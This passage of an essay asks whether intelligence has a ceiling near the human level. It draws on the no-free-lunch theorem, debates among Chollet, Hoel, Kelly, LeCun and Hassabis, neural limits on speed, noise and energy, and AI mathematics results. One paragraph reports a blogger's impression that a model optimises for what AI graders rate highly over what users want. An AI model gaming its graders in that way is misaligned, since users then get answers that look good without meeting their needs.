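In a note he later added to his essay, Hoel says he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he concedes that single AI systems now do well at many tasks without the switching between modules he had described. He expects AI to match humans' general abilities within his lifetime. This makes his position harder to defend, because he now has to explain why the trade-offs allow one system to match people's general abilities but stop it just above that level.

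### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Hoel and Chollet both appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. The theorem concerns functions that assign each input in a finite set one of a finite set of values. A search algorithm evaluates such a function at one input at a time, never repeating an input, and can use the values found so far to select the next one. The theorem is as follows.

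*Take any two such algorithms, any number of looks and any sequence of values. The number of functions on which the first algorithm sees that sequence equals the number on which the second does.*

If every possible function counts equally, both algorithms therefore have the same average on any measure of success that depends only on the values sampled.

The smallest interesting case has two possible inputs and two possible outputs, 0 and 1, which gives four functions. Suppose the aim is to find an input whose output is 1.

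| Function | Value at input 1 | Value at input 2 | Looks needed, starting at input 1 | Looks needed, starting at input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Never finds one | Never finds one |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm can only choose which input to check first, because only one input then remains. If it starts at input 1, it finds the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 on the four functions, and if it starts at input 2, it finds 00, 10, 01 and 11. Each sequence appears once either way, which proves the theorem for this case. With more inputs, the proof repeats the same step. Among the functions that match the values found so far, every possible value occurs equally often at any unchecked input.

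A similar theorem covers learning. Suppose a learner sees the value at input 1 and has to predict the value at input 2. If it sees a 0, the function is A or B, and any prediction is right for exactly one of them. If it sees a 1, the same holds for C and D. Every learner is therefore right on two functions out of four, which is no better than guessing. In his 2017 essay, Chollet took this version to show that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

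The conclusion depends on giving every function equal weight. Suppose the unchanging functions, A and D, each occur 40% of the time, and B and C each occur 10% of the time. A learner that expects to see the same value again is right 80% of the time, while one that expects a change is right only 20% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the functions aren't equally likely.

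### Why a regular world is different

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the point with coin flips in MIRI's reply to Chollet. A forecaster who treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely can never learn anything. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the forecaster still gives tails a 50% chance on the next flip.

A better forecaster can use Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next flip is heads. This is one half before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The forecaster assumes only that the coin has some fixed tendency, and estimates it from the flips.

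A forecaster who looks for a pattern gains a great deal when there is one and loses little when there isn't. If a coin lands heads 73 times in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives the exact sequence about 6,500 times the probability that a constant 50–50 forecast gives it. If the coin lands heads 50 times instead, the rule gives the sequence about an eighth of the probability that the 50–50 forecast does.

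Yudkowsky uses such examples to rank methods by how general they are. A forecaster who always gives heads a 73% chance is right about only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed tendency, but not a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. Solomonoff induction ranks above the person. It is a mathematical ideal that covers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer could run it, but it shows that a method can be more general than a human without succeeding on every possible sequence.

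In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues made a similar argument about machine learning. They measured the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. For instance, fewer than one in 500 trillion sequences of 100 coin flips could come from a program of 50 bits or less. Real data are generally much simpler. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, and that networks designed for images found regularities even in data unrelated to images.

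The theorem shows that no mind can learn without some assumption about the world. But the assumption that the world contains simple patterns is very broad and can support many different abilities. Nor can the theorem place a ceiling at the human level. Averaged over all possible functions, a human predicts no better than a fruit fly, so if the theorem ruled out minds well above ours, it would also rule out human minds being well above a fly's. Hoel recognises that the theorem ignores how likely different problems are and says he relies on a looser principle that also covers evolution and engineering, so his case has to rest on evidence about real trade-offs.

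### Chollet: the surroundings as the bottleneck

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities, and that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that our environment, not our brain, is now the bottleneck.

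Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience and a body of some kind, but denies that much follows from this. No human ancestor ever had to control an octopus's body, so there was no selection for a human brain that could. Engineers built wheels although animals never evolved them, so the lack of an evolved solution is not evidence that no solution exists. People have also learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon, which nothing in their evolution prepared them for. Octopuses have done neither, so the problem of being human is apparently much broader than the problem of being an octopus.

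He also argues that differences between people, even between exceptional and ordinary people, reveal little about how much minds in general can differ. All humans have nearly the same brain design, because sexual reproduction breaks up complicated new combinations of genes. If a new ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Similarly, the fact that no chimpanzee has come close to building a rocket was never evidence that humans couldn't build one.

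The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some people have had great influence, but he thinks a larger population of average minds, running faster than ours, would speed up scientific discovery.

The animal evidence supports Chollet's premise that surroundings affect how useful intelligence is. Planning an escape helps little in open water, and a child learns far more from a skilled group than alone. But humans have repeatedly changed their surroundings, with cooking, tools and writing, and each change let a capable brain do more. Chollet was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and he wrote in the same essay that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single human.

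### A bound on efficiency

Chollet later made a more precise argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which set out to define intelligence in a way that lets us compare systems with each other and with humans. In the definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

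Chollet has kept to this idea. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. In a conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he called for tests of how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills, with humans as the model.

In March 2026 posts quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher, since at some point the ball is already very round. He thinks individual humans are not quite at the bound. He wrote that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but that people can get most of these from external tools.

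If intelligence is a ratio of this kind, it has a ceiling, for machines as well as animals. But a learner with limited efficiency can still master more skills by taking in more examples. Suppose the best possible learner needs 16 examples to master a skill and a person needs 20. From the same number of examples, the best learner could master only 25% more skills than the person. A machine only as efficient as the person could master a thousand times as many skills if it took in a thousand times as many examples. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, makes the related point that people can run more AI systems by building more data centres.

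It is also unknown how close humans are to the bound. Chollet gives no figure in the posts that Smith quotes. A test that compares machines with people can show that a machine learns less efficiently than a person, but it can't measure how far a person falls short of the best possible learner.

The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, argues that any such bound depends on the kind of problem. People can consider only a handful of things at once, so they have to simplify. Simplifying worked well for tracking a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool, but it works badly for a protein, whose shape depends on thousands of parts that all affect one another. People can record facts about all the parts in a notebook, but they still can't think about them all together. Towell therefore thinks Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a round ball holds only for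 the kinds of problems that evolution tested.

This is a good objection to the claim that external tools make up for most of what human brains lack. It is weaker against the bound itself, because Towell accepts that humans are close to the bound for learning from few examples, although nobody has measured that either.

### Tasks with a ceiling of their own

Some tasks do have a ceiling, which comes from the task itself and not from the brain. No one, however intelligent, can reliably predict more than half the flips of a fair coin. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many real tasks contain a lot of such unavoidable error and that people are already close to the limit. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections.

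Smith adds that better measurements may not help much. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days.

Kelly argues that even physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that a biologist cannot make a cell age faster by thinking about it. He uses "thinkism" to mean overlooking the need for experiments and the time they take.

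In the cost-benefit model, these are reasons to expect the benefits of intelligence to level off for some tasks. They are more convincing than the argument from niches because they apply to any mind, but they have to be assessed task by task. Unavoidable error limits election forecasts but not mathematical proofs, and an experimenter who chooses better experiments may need fewer of them.

### When can anyone improve on evolution?

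If greater intelligence would be an improvement, why have humans not evolved it already? In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), which concerns medical and genetic enhancement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg use this question to test proposed improvements. Evolved traits are often well adjusted in ways that nobody understands, so Bostrom and Sandberg advise being suspicious of any proposed improvement unless one of three answers is available.

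One answer is that the trade-offs have changed since the optimum evolved. Trade-offs can depend on conditions. For example, the larvae of the Fribourg flies bred for learning did badly only when food was scarce. A human brain 20% larger would need roughly 100 kcal more a day, about as much as a banana provides. That might have mattered a great deal to an early human in a bad season, but it matters little to someone with plenty of food. Caesarean sections have also made a large head less dangerous at birth.

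Another answer is that people want something different from what natural selection favours. Having fewer young was a disadvantage for the large-brained guppies, but many people would accept a smaller family in exchange for a better mind. *There are no free lunches* applies this point to the kinds of mental skills humans evolved. Our ancestors' success depended heavily on getting on with their group, and a likeable person could often rely on someone else's cleverness. Selection therefore did not always favour the skills that help people understand or change the world.

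The remaining answer is that evolution could not reach a better brain design. Like the vertebrate eye with its blind spot, the brain may be stuck with a design that small steps cannot improve. Engineers can make many changes at once or start over with a new design.

All three answers can be given for intelligence, so the fact that human intelligence settled at its present level is weak evidence against higher levels. It is still good evidence against small changes made under the old conditions and for the old purposes. The test removes one reason for thinking that greater intelligence is out of reach, but it does not show that anybody can achieve it.

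### Why people are not smarter already

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that many mental abilities have a best level, and that exceeding it would make thinking worse.

Sometimes strengthening an ability can harm performance on the same task. Stimulant drugs that sharpen attention tend to help people who concentrate poorly, but can make those who already concentrate well do worse. A driver who concentrates only on the car in front may not notice a cyclist. In other cases, improving one ability harms another. Remembering every detail can make it harder to see what different events have in common, and people who cannot forget a terrible experience may suffer from it for years.

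This is an important qualification to Bostrom and Sandberg's first answer, because more food would not resolve a conflict between concentrating and staying alert. It also casts doubt on the case for a simple pill that raises intelligence.

But the evidence comes from adjusting a human brain without changing its design. Turning the dial of a well-tuned radio in either direction makes the reception worse, but a better aerial could still improve it. Hills and Hertwig show that human abilities may be near the best settings for a human brain, which is an evolved optimum rather than a ceiling on intelligence.

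Another kind of mind might also avoid some of these conflicts more easily. *There are no free lunches* suggests that a machine could switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, using different settings to concentrate and to stay alert. People can do this a little, but they cannot, for example, choose to weaken their memory for an hour to be more creative.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

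The public dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025 was about the same premise, that evolution made human minds specialists. According to The Decoder, LeCun's main example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because we lack the memory to follow many possible lines of play. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he adds that if human intelligence were general, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess.

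Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he regards the human brain as roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, so he thinks it could in principle learn anything computable. He also thought chess supported his side. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but he and other people do remarkable things with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, and humans invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

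LeCun and his co-authors answer by counting possible problems. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from ten yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. With 40 facts, writing down a typical rule would take about a trillion entries. People can therefore learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules.

The count is correct, but it has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem. Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. A learner that can't learn them could still learn most of the rules that matter in a world with regularities.

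Hassabis's argument has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't account for how long a computation takes. Being able to compute something eventually doesn't mean being able to do it in time to be useful. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could follow any computer program, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take almost 32 years. An ordinary laptop does that many in about a second. Kelly had raised this objection in 2017 against people who expect silicon to reproduce human thought.

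Much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun takes it to mean able to learn anything, while Hassabis takes it to mean able to learn an open-ended range of things, including many that evolution never prepared us for. They hardly disagree about a ceiling. LeCun tells Manyika there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in all domains, and he and his co-authors want machines that learn to exceed them. LeCun sees the specialisation of human intelligence as a reason to expect that machines can do better, whereas Kelly and Hoel see it as a reason for doubt.

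### What each side needs from biology

Kelly, Hoel and Chollet are right that evolved minds fit particular ways of life. But to conclude that intelligence has a limit near the human level, each needs a further premise that animal studies either do not test or do not support.

| Argument | Further premise | Animal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly: humans may be at the maximum | Human abilities are close to a physical limit | Other species surpass us at some tasks |
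| Hoel: no mind can be best at everything | The trade-offs already prevent any mind from being far above humans | Animals pay for better learning largely with growth, survival or offspring |
| Chollet in 2017: surroundings are the bottleneck | Nobody can change the surroundings enough to make a better brain useful | Surroundings matter, but humans have changed theirs |
| Chollet in 2026: intelligence is a ratio with a bound | Humans are close to the bound | No test has measured the distance |

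Their critics have to show only that a mind could be much better than people at many things that matter, not that it could be unlimited or the best at everything. Evolution has produced such a gap once, between humans and other apes, using the same sort of neurons.

Even so, the critics cannot use the animal evidence to estimate how far above humans a mind could be. The evidence also comes entirely from brains, which run on food, grow from embryos and send signals through living cells. A mind made of something else could escape the limits that are specific to biology, but not any that apply to all thinking, and it might face new limits of its own.

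## Which biological limits apply to machines

Neuroscientists have worked out fairly exact limits on what nerve cells can do, and some also apply to machines. The Scientific American survey covers four limits: how fast signals travel, how much space the wiring takes, how thin a nerve fibre can be and how much energy each signal uses.

### Speed and wiring

Neurons send signals along axons, thin fibres that can reach distant parts of the brain. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the energy. Axons have not evolved to be thick enough to make up for the longer distances in large brains, so a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

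The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a human brain 15 cm long. Light in a fibre covers 3,000 km in that time. Slow axons therefore limit only nerve tissue, whereas the speed of light limits every physical computer. It already matters to chip designers, because light travels only about 10 cm in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor.

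Wiring also takes up space. Axons and the other branches of neurons fill about 60% of the brain's grey matter, according to *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003). The paper cites an analysis in which this share minimizes signal delays. Thinner branches would let neurons sit closer together but would carry signals more slowly.

Larger brains need disproportionately more long-distance wiring. Across 59 mammal species, white matter volume rises as grey matter volume to the power of about 1.23. White matter makes up 44% of the human cortex, and at this rate it would make up about 57% of a cortex with ten times as much grey matter. Brains save space by leaving most distant neurons unconnected. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly linked, compared with one in a million for neurons far apart.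 *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that large brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy.

Any physical computer needs space for its connections, and chips are no better than brains at fitting them in. In 2003, wiring filled up to 90% of a chip, partly because chips had only a few flat layers of wires, while a brain can run its axons in any direction. But a data centre can cover as much land as its owner can buy, whereas an animal has to carry its brain around.

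### The thinnest useful axon

Smaller neurons with thinner axons would shorten the distances, but they would be noisier. An axon carries a signal by opening ion channels, tiny pores that let charged atoms through its membrane. Heat makes these channels open and close at random. In a thick axon the random openings mostly average out, but a thin axon has too few channels for that. Signal quality improves only with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling it takes four times as many channels and four times the energy.

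Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated rodent and squid axons to find out when noise from ion channels becomes a problem. Axons more than 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide were reliable. A squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide sent about one false signal per second and lost about a quarter of the information in its signals over 2 mm. Below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, false signals became so frequent that communication broke down. Both types of axon showed the same kinds of noise, although they have different ion channels and work at very different temperatures.

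Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. The simulations suggest a less severe limit, and one important class of axons in the cerebellum evidently works at an average of 0.2 micrometres. The local axons of cortical neurons average 0.3 micrometres, so they could evolve to be at most about three times thinner.

That minimum width depends on ion channels and applies only to nerves, but the conflict between small size, low noise and low energy use also affects machines. When the survey first appeared in 2011, the latest chips had transistors 22 nanometres across, about a fifth as wide as the thinnest workable axon. The survey predicted trouble at about 10 nanometres, where one boron atom more or less could make a transistor unpredictable. By the time the updated version appeared, as Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*,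 chip features had shrunk to 14 nanometres. Engineers can respond to such problems by redesigning the transistor.

Noise may also limit how long a chain of reasoning can be. Laughlin and Sejnowski suggest that noise builds up from one stage of processing to the next. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. Digital circuits largely avoid this because each component restores its signal to a clean 0 or 1. AI models that run on those circuits still make many mistakes, but other software can catch some of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude finished a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. The proof was 13 million lines long and took Claude 11 days, with little human help, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

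### The energy in a signal

A brain uses much more energy to move information than to process it. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated the two separately in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. The whole brain uses about 20 watts.

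The energy supply severely limits how much a brain can do at once. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that it allows neurons in the human cortex to send, on average, less than one signal per second. Together, the axons could in principle carry about a terabit per second, roughly the capacity of the internet's backbone in 2002, but they never approach that rate. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons quiet. Synapses, the contact points between neurons, also fail to pass on 50–90% of the signals that reach them, which halves the energy use of grey matter without necessarily losing information.

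Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding*, compared light-sensitive cells from several species of fly. Cells that could transmit more information per second also used more energy for each bit, so a fly with sharper sight than it needs wastes a lot of energy.

Chips also use more energy to move information than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. Moving information takes energy in any machine, but the amount depends on the technology.

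Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, whatever the computer is made of. The addition in that example uses about 200,000 times the minimum for erasing 32 bits. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation achieves 100 million times fewer bits per joule than physics allows. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show whether chips or neurons are more efficient. But both chips and neurons are so far from the physical minimum that it gives no reason to expect a ceiling on intelligence near the human level. Laughlin himself doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

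### Twenty watts and 55 gigawatts

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, enough for 2.8 billion brains at 20 watts each. But a brain needs a body, and an adult at rest uses roughly 100 watts in total, so the same power would sustain about 550 million people. Only part of the electricity went to AI, since data centres also store files, stream video and run business software.

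Brains and data centres have very different energy budgets. A brain's energy has to come from what one animal can eat, and an ape living on raw food would need to feed for more than two hours a day to fuel a human brain. Drawing the brain's 20 watts from a power socket would use 175 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $18 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. We can learn little about efficiency from this comparison, because nobody can measure the work of brains and data centres on one scale.

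A brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one, according to an analysis by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory reported in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). The owner of a computer, by contrast, can turn it off or give it another job.

### What takes the place of food, predators and birth

Building and running a capable machine is still expensive, and some of the costs have rough counterparts in animals.

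| Limit on an animal's brain | Nearest counterpart for a machine | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Electricity and chips | Owners can buy more, as far as factories and power grids can supply it |
| Slow growth and fewer young | Time and money for training | Developers can copy a trained model |
| Predators | Competing models, and owners who withdraw a model that does not pay | Developers can reuse a withdrawn model's methods |
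| The size of the mother's pelvis | The size of a chip or a building | Developers can link many chips and many buildings |
| Learning from experience | Data and experiments | Copies can share what one model learned, but experiments still take time |

Copying probably makes the largest difference. Every child has to grow a brain and learn to speak, but a trained model can be copied, so its users share the cost of training. If training costs $1 billion and a billion people use the model, that is $1 per person. A model that costs ten times as much to train is worth building if each user values the improvement at more than $9, leaving aside the cost of running it. Developers still reach a point where further improvement does not pay, but that point depends on prices and the number of users, both of which can change within a year.

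Data may be harder to increase than money. In August 2025, *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues) said that AI's performance was approaching a plateau as new data became scarce. It argues that tight limits on energy, time and data force a brain to find compact rules that it can apply after one or two examples, whereas AI makes up for weaker methods with enormous resources. This plausibly explains why people learn efficiently, but an inefficient learner can still become very capable with enough resources, and AI's mathematical results of late 2026 do not look like a plateau. A scarcity of human writing may matter less in mathematics, where a model can attempt new problems and a computer can check the answers.

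Kevin Kelly points out that faster thinking does not speed up experiments on the physical world. A machine could run many at once, but each would still take just as long.

### Training as a niche

If an animal's abilities fit the problems its ancestors faced, a machine's abilities might fit the problems it met in training. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), a paper in interview form, applies the niche argument to AI. Oudeyer agrees with Kevin Kelly that intelligence has no single scale and that human minds are not general. He adds that the human niche consists largely of other people, whose tools, words and customs keep changing, so a machine must also cope with such change to be intelligent among humans.

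He saw little sign of this in AI research at the time. Few of the tests for machines that learn by trial and error involved social interaction. Developers were working on adult language, even though infants guess what other people want and offer to help well before they can speak.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. First it learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Then they reward it for answers that people, other AI models or automatic checks rate as good. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues argued that the first stage still affects everything the model does. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same.

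The same team later tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better when the right answer was likely text than when it was unlikely text. Both models are now several generations old. The results show that training leaves a model with uneven abilities and that further training can make them more even, but they don't imply a ceiling on those abilities.

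Current models' abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to about 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

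Arithmetic explains part of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Even so, models that can prove new theorems still make mistakes when counting mugs.

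Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate test of visual reasoning, shows a similar pattern. In one comparison, models misidentified an object, a person or a role 181 times but converted a scene to the wrong viewpoint only 13 times. When the same models ran as agents, which can work through a task in many steps, they made 147 identification errors and 14 viewpoint errors.

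Niches may explain why language models' abilities are uneven. Animals have needed to see predators and food for hundreds of millions of years, while language models learn mainly from text. The unevenness would then resemble that of the reed warbler, which recognises a cuckoo's egg but not its chick. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and the way models take in images may matter as much as what they learn from.

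Training rewards may also shape what a model does well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. This is one writer's impression, but it is consistent with graders forming a large part of the model's niche.

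In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Checking answers provides a clear reward during training and filters out errors afterwards. If a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 1,000, it has a 99% chance of succeeding when given 5,000 independent attempts and a program that rejects every faulty proof. A model that gives good business advice once in 1,000 attempts is almost useless if nobody can tell which advice is good.

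A machine's niche is easier to change than an animal's. Developers can add pictures, conversations or physical tasks to a model's training within months. They still need a way to recognise good answers, which is hard for tasks such as advising a company or comforting a friend.

### Mathematics beyond the human level

The clearest evidence against a ceiling at the human level comes from mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The proofs take different approaches, and both companies published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

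The conjecture is about two ways of reducing a square grid of numbers to a single number. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Larger grids have far more products to add up, over six billion for a 13 by 13 grid. The determinant has a shortcut that needs fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions at that size. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. No method that uses only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of the grid's size as the grid grows.

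The companies' models produced other major results that autumn. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI settled how fast the work of multiplying two square grids of numbers must grow as the grids get larger, a question open since 1969. The best possible exponent is 2.25, so doubling the length of each side multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reported that OpenAI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September. Each has carried a $1 million reward since 2000. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

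Human mathematicians had worked on these questions for decades without an answer, so the level people have reached at proving theorems is not an upper limit. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who called the progress unprecedented and said it had advanced decades of mathematical work in a few days. Evolution did not select humans for skill at algebraic complexity theory, so it would have been surprising if the human level in that field were the highest possible.

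A system that does in days what the best human experts had not done in 47 years is above the human level in a way that matters. This holds even if, as someone who believes in a ceiling could reply, the models learned from human mathematics and people might have found the same proofs eventually. The results do little to challenge Chollet's later position, that intelligence is a bounded ratio of skill gained to experience, because they do not show whether the models learn more from each example than a person does or simply take in more examples and try more ideas.

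Results in mathematics also do not show that the models are general. Mathematics is almost ideal for current training, because a computer can check every step and no experiments are needed. A model that surpasses people at mathematics might be ordinary at raising a child or settling a strike, and those tasks have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs, to test how well it does.

### Limits that no mind can escape

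VP ≠ VNP, if true, limits every mind, because even a more intelligent being could not find a shortcut that does not exist. With Ryser's formula, a standard way to calculate permanents, each extra row roughly doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more rows in the same time. This limit is strict, but it applies to only one kind of calculation and does not depend on human ability.

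People can easily be wrong about where such limits are. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple conditions can all be true at once. These algorithms refute the exponential time hypothesis, which many computer scientists had treated as a probable limit on how fast anyone could solve 3-SAT. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, is still open.

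A problem can also leave little room to improve on a good answer. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, other researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so even a perfect mind could have shortened his by at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%. In May 2004, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible, after calculations that would have taken a single computer about 85 years.

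By March 2003, greater intelligence could no longer improve the result on this task, although nobody could be sure of that until a proof came 14 months later. Most practical problems have no such proof. Nobody has calculated how much better the best possible cancer treatment or school system would be than the present one, so it is unclear how much a more intelligent machine could improve either.
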